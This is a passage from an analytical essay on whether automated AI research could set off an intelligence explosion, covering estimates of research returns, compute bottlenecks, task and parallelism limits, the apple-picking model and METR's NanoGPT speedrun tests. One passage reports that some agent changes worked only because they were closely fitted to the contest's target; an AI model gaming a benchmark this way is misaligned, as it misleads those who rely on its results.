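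Tadepalli estimates the return on capability from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. If research tasks vary in length as METR's 96 test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still done by people. The estimated return on capability is 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimated return on efficiency is 1.07, and it was lower than the return on capability in 80 per cent of simulations that varied the inputs.

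If this is right, rapid gains in capability can't make up for slow gains in efficiency, which counts against doubling *r* because of capability gains. But part of the disagreement is about labels, since Tadepalli counts better work on a task that AI could already do as efficiency, while Forethought counts it as capability. The argument also relies on the large assumption that 96 test tasks resemble the work of an AI laboratory.

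### What counts of researchers leave out

Most of the estimates measure research effort by counting people or their papers. Ho and Whitfill point out that AI research also involves many training runs, which these counts leave out, so they tried a measure that includes compute. They used data on OpenAI since late 2022. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training became roughly three times as efficient each year. The natural logarithms of these growth factors are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1.

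They estimate that compute takes about two thirds of research spending. With these cost shares as the weights, their figures give

$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

If staff were the only input, the same data would give 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.29. Including compute lowers the estimate from above the threshold to below it, because compute grew faster than staff.

This calculation applies to a laboratory whose compute keeps growing. On a fixed stock of chips, only labour would grow, and it has only a third of the weight. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which puts every central estimate below 1. The interval for language models, the only one in the table that excluded 1, becomes 0.36 to 1.07. The factor of three is a rough guide because it is uncertain how far extra labour can replace compute.

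In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the central estimates from before this division, between 1.2 and 1.9. They conclude that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion, but they warn that the data are limited and discuss compute as a separate obstacle. Treating compute separately is reasonable, but a reader who takes only the conclusion about diminishing returns will be too confident.

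Other flaws in the data may make the estimates too low. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which language models took largely from computer vision. A count of OpenAI's staff misses the university researchers whose work OpenAI used. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies, so including universities would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of *r*.

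The records of progress are just as limited. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate, so they had to assume steady progress, although reasoning models may have sped it up. Cunningham and colleagues make the same assumption when they divide one growth rate by the other, but they don't expect it to hold once AI starts to speed up research. If effort suddenly jumped, progress would respond to the extra effort before the problems got harder, and an estimate made in between could be badly wrong.

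Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data, and that experiments are now the best way to learn more. One experiment would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how much each group discovers. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. A third would separate the gains due to better algorithms from those due to better data. They don't expect experiments to settle the question, partly because a test at the largest scale requires as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford.

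### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by elimination. They work out how much of the improvement in AI models is due to extra compute and credit the rest to algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives a clear example. On its scale, models trained with the same compute improve by 0.297 units a year, while multiplying compute by 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms) adds 0.168 units. A year of better algorithms is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

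$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Among models with the best algorithms of their time, the paper's estimate is about ninefold a year, with a range from 3 to 40.

Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates. Ho and others found in 2024 that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, became about three times as efficient each year. For the whole development process, Whitfill and others estimated in 2025 that efficiency rose 3.5-fold a year, and Ho estimated in 2026 that it rose tenfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and others, 2025) found that pretraining efficiency rose only 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

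The last column of the table shows what each rate implies if research effort triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues assume tripling because lab staff has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and others, small models | 1.5× | 0.37 |
| Gundlach and others, largest models | 2.5× | 0.83 |
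| Ho and others, pretraining | 3× | 1.00 |
| Whitfill and others, whole process | 3.5× | 1.14 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, all models | 6× | 1.63 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best algorithms | 9× | 2.00 |
| Ho, whole process | 10× | 2.10 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure and so get an *r* of exactly 1. That value comes from dividing one round number by another, so it isn't evidence that the true *r* is exactly 1. The rates also differ partly because they measure different things. A rate for the whole process should be higher than one for pretraining alone, but that can't explain the gap between 3.5-fold and tenfold, since both describe the whole process.

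Estimates within a single study can also range widely. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that puts the gain at between two- and sixfold a year, which corresponds to an *r* between 0.63 and 1.63.

Tadepalli tries to measure the more relevant quantity, the efficiency of running a model. The primary estimate uses the prices of models that anyone can download. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, Tadepalli finds that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year. Because this estimate covers few models and a short period, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates based on training, which lowers the rate to 2.5-fold a year. Staff grew almost as fast, at about 2.4-fold a year, which gives the *r* of 1.07.

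Tadepalli deliberately leaves experimental compute out of the model. With Ho and Whitfill's measure of effort, which includes compute, the same rate of progress would give about 0.8.

In Tadepalli's simulations, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the data are noisy and describe the past. The simulations are more useful for deciding what to measure next, because knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for the other five inputs together. Both returns exceeded 1 in 85 per cent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

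### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and his co-authors also give a reason to doubt that algorithmic efficiency grows independently of compute. They compared modern language models with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one fragment at a time. In very small training runs, all the innovations they tested combined to make training only about 7.9 times as efficient, whereas an earlier estimate for a decade of progress was 22,000 times. They argue that most of the difference is due to scale, because some of the most important innovations save much more compute in large runs than in small ones.

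Suppose researchers discover a method that saves no compute in a small training run, halves the compute needed in a run 100 times as large, and halves it again with each further hundredfold increase. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, even if nobody discovered anything else, measured efficiency would rise by about 27 per cent a year.

An estimate of *r* is too high if it credits research with efficiency gains that come from growing scale. Suppose measured efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so *r* appears to be 1. If growing scale alone raises efficiency by 27 per cent a year, research raises it only about 2.4-fold, and *r* is about 0.78. If the stock of chips were fixed, the gain from scale would stop.

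Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. If compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too, however good the algorithms became. Automated researchers could then discover vastly better algorithms that no existing computer could exploit.

They also offer a more hopeful explanation. Laboratories may have found methods that work well at large scales because they expected to build larger models, and so had little reason to look for others. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers would turn to methods that work at the scale they had. Past data can't distinguish the two explanations, because compute grew throughout.

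The record may also contain fewer discoveries than its smooth growth suggests. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 72 per cent of the gains at the scale of 2023, measured in doublings, came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Two discoveries are a poor basis for predicting how often automated researchers would make new ones, even though dividing the total gain by the number of years gives a steady rate.

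The low rate for small models probably underestimates the rate at a leading laboratory, which already has enough chips to benefit from methods that work only at large scale. An intelligence explosion on fixed chips depends on how quickly research improves efficiency at the scale those chips allow. To estimate this, researchers would need efficiency measurements at several scales and the training compute of recent models. Outsiders have only uncertain estimates of that compute for models released since 2024.

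## Bottlenecks and the exhaustion of easy gains

A feedback loop that is strong enough to accelerate progress today can become too weak after a few more doublings, because the elasticities that determine its strength can change. Cunningham and colleagues think this is likely as AI advances. Research could run short of human labour, data or computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls a shortage of compute for experiments one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, which would have to run on a fixed stock of chips.

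### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a week. With a thousand researchers it could choose and design those experiments far better, but it would still get only ten results a week. The value of the extra researchers depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily compute can replace researchers' labour. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising firm raises its compute per researcher by about σ per cent. If relative wages double, it buys 41 per cent more compute per researcher when σ is 0.5 and four times as much when σ is 2. Labour and compute are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

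A standard formula for research effort is

$$R = \left(s K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-s) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where *K* is experimental compute, *L* is labour (human or automated) and *s* is compute's initial share of the cost. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^{s}L^{1-s}$. In the table, both inputs start at 1 and account for half the cost each, and then labour grows while compute stays fixed.

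| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.69 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.33 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 8.31 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

Doubling labour raises effort by between 33 and 46 per cent in every column, so a laboratory that had only doubled its staff could hardly tell which value of σ applied. Increasing labour from 100 to 1,000 times its original level adds almost nothing to effort when σ is 0.5, but multiplies it nearly ninefold when σ is 2.

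With complements, extra labour matters less and less, which can push a loop below the threshold. Suppose *r* is 3 and better software increases only the number of automated researchers. Progress accelerates as long as *r* times labour's share of the cost is above 1. That product starts at 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and falls to 1 when labour's share has dropped to a third. With complements, this always happens eventually, but it may happen too late to matter. If σ is 0.5, it happens after software efficiency has doubled once. If σ is 0.8, it takes four doublings, and if σ is 0.9, it takes nine, by which time the software is 512 times as efficient.

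*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the long-run conditions for an explosion in each case. If σ is above 1, the usual condition that *r* exceeds 1 is enough. If σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed chips requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

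They tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

Their second specification counts experiments instead of compute. If a laboratory needs to test ideas at close to the scale of its largest models, each test gets more expensive as those models grow. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies didn't shift their spending towards people. This gives a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

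The data can't show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and no direct record of research compute, so they took a ratio from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. The second specification therefore assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that its estimate could be badly wrong. If the first specification were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of one to three.

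The dispute depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from the same limited data that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow this way, and that nobody knows whether they must. The best reply to the pessimistic case is that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the result at full scale, researchers can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. A fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions, but one that improved with each generation of AI would keep loosening the constraint. Extrapolating may be difficult, because some of the most valuable past innovations saved little compute in small runs.

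### Tasks that AI can't do

Many things besides experiments could hold research back. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) divides research into many tasks, some for machines and some for people, and asks how much faster a fixed budget would produce results if the machines improved. (The Jones law comes from a different economist, Charles Jones.) His main case combines the tasks by a harmonic mean, in which the slowest tasks matter most. This is equivalent to setting σ to 0.5.

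Suppose machines account for a third of research spending and then become infinitely productive. With the same staff, output could rise only to 1.5 times its old level, because the human tasks would take as long as before. The laboratory could also spend the saved third of its budget on hiring, which would increase its staff by half. Together, these gains would make progress 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

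The same formula gives the limits for AI that is infinitely good at a narrower or wider range of tasks.

| Tasks done by infinitely productive AI | Maximum speed of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 1.44 times |
| All of today's machine tasks | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and a quarter of human tasks | 4 times |
| All machine tasks and half of human tasks | 9 times |
| All machine tasks and nine tenths of human tasks | 225 times |

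Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. In this example, a tenfold acceleration is impossible until AI takes over about half of the tasks humans still do, however good it is at those it already does.

Jones's evidence that bottlenecks are this strong comes partly from a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found that tasks or team members were complements in all of the hundreds of scientific and technical fields it covered. The harmonic mean fitted the typical field. However, the study looked at differences between people, not between machines. Jones also points out that a computer can run a large regression in a minute that he couldn't finish by hand in his lifetime, yet progress in economics hasn't sped up anywhere near as much. This is good evidence about tools that do one task extremely well, but weaker evidence about AI, which may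 learn the neighbouring tasks too.

Jones makes this reply himself. He thinks a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly every task is cognitive, such as pure mathematics or software design, and much less in particle physics or drug development. AI research falls between them because it is largely software but depends on experiments. Tadepalli also treats research tasks as complements, but lets the share that only people can do shrink as AI improves, so a self-improvement loop can keep removing its own bottlenecks. The last few human tasks still matter a great deal, because in Jones's formula halving the human share quadruples the maximum speed. Chan and colleagues judge that hard-to-automate tasks needn't prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, although the evidence for this is indirect.

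### Agents working in parallel

Even if AI could do every task, a laboratory might not be able to use all its agents at once. Trammell's ceiling on useful research effort has two sources. The first is the need to finish some steps before starting others, as in his robot factory. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but only advances such as faster chips shorten each experiment. The second is the need to coordinate agents, which have to divide the work without duplicating it, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. A laboratory can't avoid this problem by testing every possible setting of a model's weights, because a model with 10 trillion one-bit weights would have $2^{10\text{ trillion}}$ possible settings.

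Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how severely work that agents can't share can limit a project's speed. Suppose a project takes one agent 100 days, and agents can share all but 10 days of that work. Ten agents finish in 19 days and a hundred in just under 11, but no number of agents can finish in less than 10.

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects), Nathan Lambert uses Amdahl's law to argue that AI will improve itself without a fast takeoff. He accepts that models are becoming central to AI development, but expects losses and repetition to increase as laboratories add agents and compute, so progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, but fewer people benefit from 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. The agents are also so similar that they tend to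 propose the same solutions.

Lambert also argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a single measure of error, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the rest of the model. He compares today's excitement with the excitement over automated machine learning during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, and says the technology never changed how he worked. He adds that people will still decide which projects get computing power, though he considers this a small source of friction.

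A reader of Interconnects asked whether the friction in this argument is permanent or only today's bottleneck. A person's ability to think of tasks stops being a limit if agents can set tasks for one another. Lambert expects the agents to run into the same problem soon, but Trammell expects them to be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell also thinks developers could eventually make a team of AI researchers more varied than a human team, because a neural network is easier to alter than a brain. At present, AI teams are much less varied than human ones. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

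Losses alone don't prevent acceleration. In Burtsev's example, a laboratory that lost a fifth of each gain was still above the threshold. Lambert's conclusion holds only if losses keep growing faster than laboratories learn to reduce them. He gives reasons to expect growing losses, but no measurements. He concedes that AI will automate much of engineering and basic model research, and that it could still replace most remote workers.

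### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development much more than others, which would produce growth spurts. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts whose costs add up. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the parts, overall efficiency *A* is given by

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If AI improves only the second part, a 1 per cent gain there raises overall efficiency by 1 per cent times that part's share of the total cost. That share falls with each gain, so the same percentage improvement raises overall efficiency less each time.

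For example, suppose the run costs 100 units, of which the second part accounts for 80. Suppose also that a 1 per cent gain in the second part makes further gains there arrive 0.7 per cent faster directly, plus 1.2 per cent times its cost share *c* through more capable AI. Overall progress accelerates only if

$$0.7 + 1.2c - (1 - c) > 1$$

The term in brackets is the rate at which the second part's cost share shrinks.

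| Efficiency of second part | Total cost | Second part's share | Left side of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 1.46 |
| 2 | 60 | 67% | 1.17 |
| 4 | 40 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 8 | 30 | 33% | 0.43 |

The loop starts well above the threshold and falls below it when the second part is about 2.8 times as efficient as at the start. Even if the second part became infinitely efficient, the total would only fall to 20. The spurt can continue only if AI begins to improve the first part as well.

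A part may also be close to a natural limit. A kernel that already runs at 50 per cent of the best possible efficiency can improve only twofold, but other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in running models more efficiently, and least with new model designs. A forecaster who measured the feedback during easily checked work could therefore overestimate how long that feedback would last.

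### The apple-picking model

AI agents can already find improvements that people have missed, even in code that experts have worked on for years. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why this needn't make progress permanently faster. They compare an agent to a robot in an orchard that picks faster than a person but can't reach the upper branches. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm, and an apple's height is how hard that improvement is for an agent to find.

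If a share *h* of the apples is within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

$$h\,e^{-k_H x_H - k_A x_A} + (1-h)\,e^{-k_H x_H}$$

Here $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $k_H$ and $k_A$ are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 40 of them within the robot's reach. Let $k_A$ be 1 and $k_H$ be 0.1 per thousand dollars, so the robot picks low apples ten times as fast.

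| Spending | Robot alone picks | Person alone picks |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25 | 10 |
| $3,000 | 38 | 26 |
| $5,000 | 40 | 39 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 63 |
| $20,000 | 40 | 86 |

At a budget of just under $5,100, the robot is as good as the person, but two robots aren't as good as two people, because a second $5,000 spent on robots adds less than one apple.

The owner shouldn't wait until the robot runs out of apples before switching to people. The best time to switch is when another dollar buys the same number of apples from either, which is after

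$$x_A = \frac{1}{k_A}\ln\frac{h(k_A - k_H)}{(1-h)k_H}$$

In the example this is ln 6, or about $1,790. By then the robot has picked 33 apples, which would have cost about $4,050 with people alone, so it has saved about $2,260. From then on, people remove the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as they would have without the robot, so the robot has only given progress a one-time jump.

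If possible improvements are like apples on a tree, a new generation of agents might reach 50 apples instead of 40, but it would quickly pick most of the newly accessible ones and then stop too. Most other models of AI research imply a lasting acceleration, because they assume that AI either multiplies the productivity of human researchers or replaces them completely. They also describe the state of a technology by a single number, which can't show whether the easy improvements have already been made.

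Cunningham and Shetty give three reasons why actual progress would look smoother than this, all of which the model leaves out. Developers release new models often, people use AI to speed up their own work, and a human discovery may make new easy gains available. The last is particularly important because a new neural network design gives agents a new set of details to tune.

They give two estimates of how much agents could contribute on their own in March 2026. One is about a week of professional work on a well-optimised algorithm, and the other is around a month. They base the higher figure on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence. They support the lower one with an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who judged that an AI had made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on one task.

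In a second version of the model, picked apples make the robot taller, because improvements to AI algorithms produce better agents. Each generation picks everything within its reach, and the next generation's reach is

$$h_{t+1} = b \times \max(0,\; a_t - \bar{a})$$

where $a_t$ is the share of apples picked so far, $\bar{a}$ is the share needed to build a useful robot at all, and *b* is the extra reach gained from each further unit. With no new human work, the process sustains itself only if *b* times the density of apples at the robot's current height exceeds 1.

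Suppose each apple makes the robot 2 cm taller. If there are 0.6 apples per centimetre of height, an extra 10 cm of reach gives it 6 apples, which add 12 cm, and the next gain is larger. With only 0.4 apples per centimetre, the first 10 cm leads to another 8 cm, then 6.4 cm, and the robot stops after gaining 50 cm in all. Since the density can vary with height, a robot could grow faster and faster through thick branches and then stop at a bare stretch of trunk. People might pick enough high apples to get it past the gap, and it could then start growing again. Cunningham and Shetty present this version only as a proof of concept, and nobody has measured the density of undiscovered improvements to AI.

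### Evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers some evidence of how much agents can achieve. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) describes the contest as a small-scale version of the training that produces large language models. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 new records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

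The best human contributions were fundamental changes. Muon, a new rule for updating the weights, cut training time by 21 per cent in October 2024, and developers have since used it in models with up to a trillion weights. By April 2026 the organisers had credited four records to AI agents. One agent replaced slow loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2 per cent, and another merged two operations on the chip, for about 0.9 per cent. Cunningham and Shetty call these changes shallow, and Karpathy said much the same of the edits that autoresearch found. But many human records were also shallow, or borrowed from other projects.

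In July, METR (2026) used the speedrun to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent does better below that budget and the person above it. In the orchard example, the horizon was just under $5,100.

METR first estimated the cost of progress made by people. Two leading contestants said that six of their records, which improved the time by 9.8 per cent in total, had taken them about 140 hours. METR also used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, then raised these estimates by 58 per cent to match the contestants' reports. This gave about 16 hours for each 1 per cent improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

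The human effort needed for further speedups hardly changed as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In the Jones law, β was close to zero over that doubling of speed, so ideas weren't getting noticeably harder to find. METR finds this surprising and doubts it would hold over a wider range. The estimate of human effort is also rough, since it leaves out most of the time contestants spent thinking and the research behind any ideas they borrowed.

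METR then gave six models the code from the 78th record, which had taken 85.56 seconds to train. Each model had 32 chips and five days, and could spend up to $10,000 on its own running costs and experiments. METR reran the solutions afterwards, because a lucky run can look like an improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1 per cent faster, and Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5 per cent faster.

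By METR's figures, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4 per cent. The agents spent 70 to 90 per cent of their money on experiments, many of them probably unnecessary, while METR didn't count computing costs for the human work. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the agents, but correcting it wouldn't change the result much, because the whole gain from Opus 4.8 was worth about $3,750 of human work. Even if the model had reached its final solution almost for free, its horizon couldn't have been far above that amount.

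The assumed cost of human work matters much more.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in this assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120 and reverses the order of the two models. The highest figure exceeds the $10,000 budget, so it presumably comes from extending the curve. The measured speed-ups of 1 and 1.5 per cent are more reliable than the horizons because they don't depend on estimates of human effort.

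The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the two models' ideas but only 50 to 60 per cent of the resulting speed-up. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, but rejected changes that worked only because they were closely fitted to the contest's target. Most of the rest was "fiddling with knobs", which would be less useful in other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly combinations of the same few settings.

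These results fit the apple-picking model fairly well. Agents made quick gains at first and then fell behind the human rate, and newer models got further than older ones. However, the newer models' gains kept rising by roughly equal amounts with each doubling of spending, up to several thousand dollars, whereas the apple-picking equation predicts a firmer ceiling. The starting code already contained some improvements by AI, which may have left fewer easy ones to find.

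If a new model arrived every two months and each found another 1.5 per cent, agents alone would speed up training by about 9 per cent a year. People, with some help from AI, cut training time by 57 per cent between January 2025 and April 2026. METR concludes that agents working alone had little effect on progress in the speedrun, though they may have helped people work much faster. Results could differ at a leading laboratory, where models are much larger and some tests cost millions of dollars.

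An expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person's progress catches up with an agent's, exists only while the agent's returns diminish faster than the person's. METR notes that if agents stayed ahead at every budget across all of frontier AI research, this would meet many definitions of automated AI research. Researchers could then measure an agent's progress per dollar directly, as they now do for people.

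## How strong the feedback is in 2026

The NanoGPT speedrun's scores and history are public, but outsiders tracking research inside a leading laboratory depend on what the company decides to publish. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes these releases as patchy and voluntary, and concludes that the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

Most figures from 2026 measure activity, meaning how much of the work AI does. A few measure productivity, meaning how much more research people get done with AI than without it. Whether an acceleration can sustain itself depends instead on the strength of the feedback.

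The table sorts the main figures, which come from Anthropic's June report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an OpenAI launch post that Cunningham and colleagues quote, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which covers an index that Anthropic released in September.

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Activity |
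| Anthropic | The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Activity |
| Anthropic | Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February | Activity |
| OpenAI | Agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday in mid-August | Activity |
| OpenAI | The share of research compute spent on internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months | Activity |
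| Anthropic | Research staff reported 4 times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI | Productivity, self-reported |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the researcher in 64% of selected cases | Ability on a test |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview made some training code run 52 times as fast | Ability on a test |

No figure in the table measures feedback. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds the same gap in the evidence as a whole, with empirical support for rapid progress towards automated research but much less understanding of how far it will accelerate AI capabilities.

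### How much of the work AI does

If an engineer merges eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80 per cent of it, the other 20 per cent is still 1.6 times everything the engineer used to merge. Most of Claude's code has therefore been added to the old amount instead of replacing it, although some of the 20 per cent is automatically generated and Anthropic's records miss part of Claude's contribution. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so it would be wrong to count the fixes as four years of progress. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in merged code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

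Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that in August over 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating.

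In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The index supports a weaker claim, that Claude can do much of the work. A task can move from AL3 to AL4 without finishing any sooner if, for instance, most of the time is spent waiting for a training run.

OpenAI counts eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday, so 3.1 workdays means roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Each researcher was running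 more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but researchers also had much more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

The hundredfold rise in the share of compute used to run coding agents (coding inference) is less dramatic than it sounds. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent now. If it started at 0.1 per cent, it is now 10 per cent.

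Even so, it is probably the most informative of the activity figures, because the chips have other uses. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power they used for reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent in a week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. When chips are in such demand, a laboratory has to give up experiments to run more coding agents, so it presumably expects the agents to be worth more.

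### Why automating 80 per cent of the work may not speed it up much

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of people's time, and AI saves them 80 of those hours. They still have 20 hours of work, so by Amdahl's law they can finish at most five times as fast. If they also have to spend 15 minutes checking the AI's work for each hour saved, they spend 40 hours in total and finish 2.5 times as fast.

Claude's 80 per cent is also a share of the code, and coding is only part of research. If coding took people 40 of the 100 hours and AI eliminated 80 per cent of that time, they would save only 32 hours.

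Experiments reduce the effect further because they still need compute. The last column of the table shows the effect if labour has a third of the weight in research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's spending figures, and if labour and compute can replace each other moderately well (σ = 1).

| What AI makes free | Hours left | Speed-up of people's work | Rise in research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 hours | 20 | 5 times | 1.71 times |
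| 80 of 100 hours, with checking | 40 | 2.5 times | 1.36 times |
| 80% of coding, which took 40 hours | 68 | 1.47 times | 1.14 times |

Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as the volume of code grew, so a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change first. A retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. That is useful, but it still leaves many bugs for people to find.

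### Measures of productivity and research ability

The fourfold uplift comes from a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams in March 2026. They estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording sensibly excludes jobs like the 800 fixes. Their answers are still guesses about a situation nobody observed, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

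Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey, published in May, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of an earlier Anthropic report, warns that calibrated answers to questions like these are difficult to get. It adds that AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated, a possibility that METR thinks Anthropic's argument missed.

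Anthropic tested Claude models' research judgement directly, using 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher took an unproductive detour. It showed the models each session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

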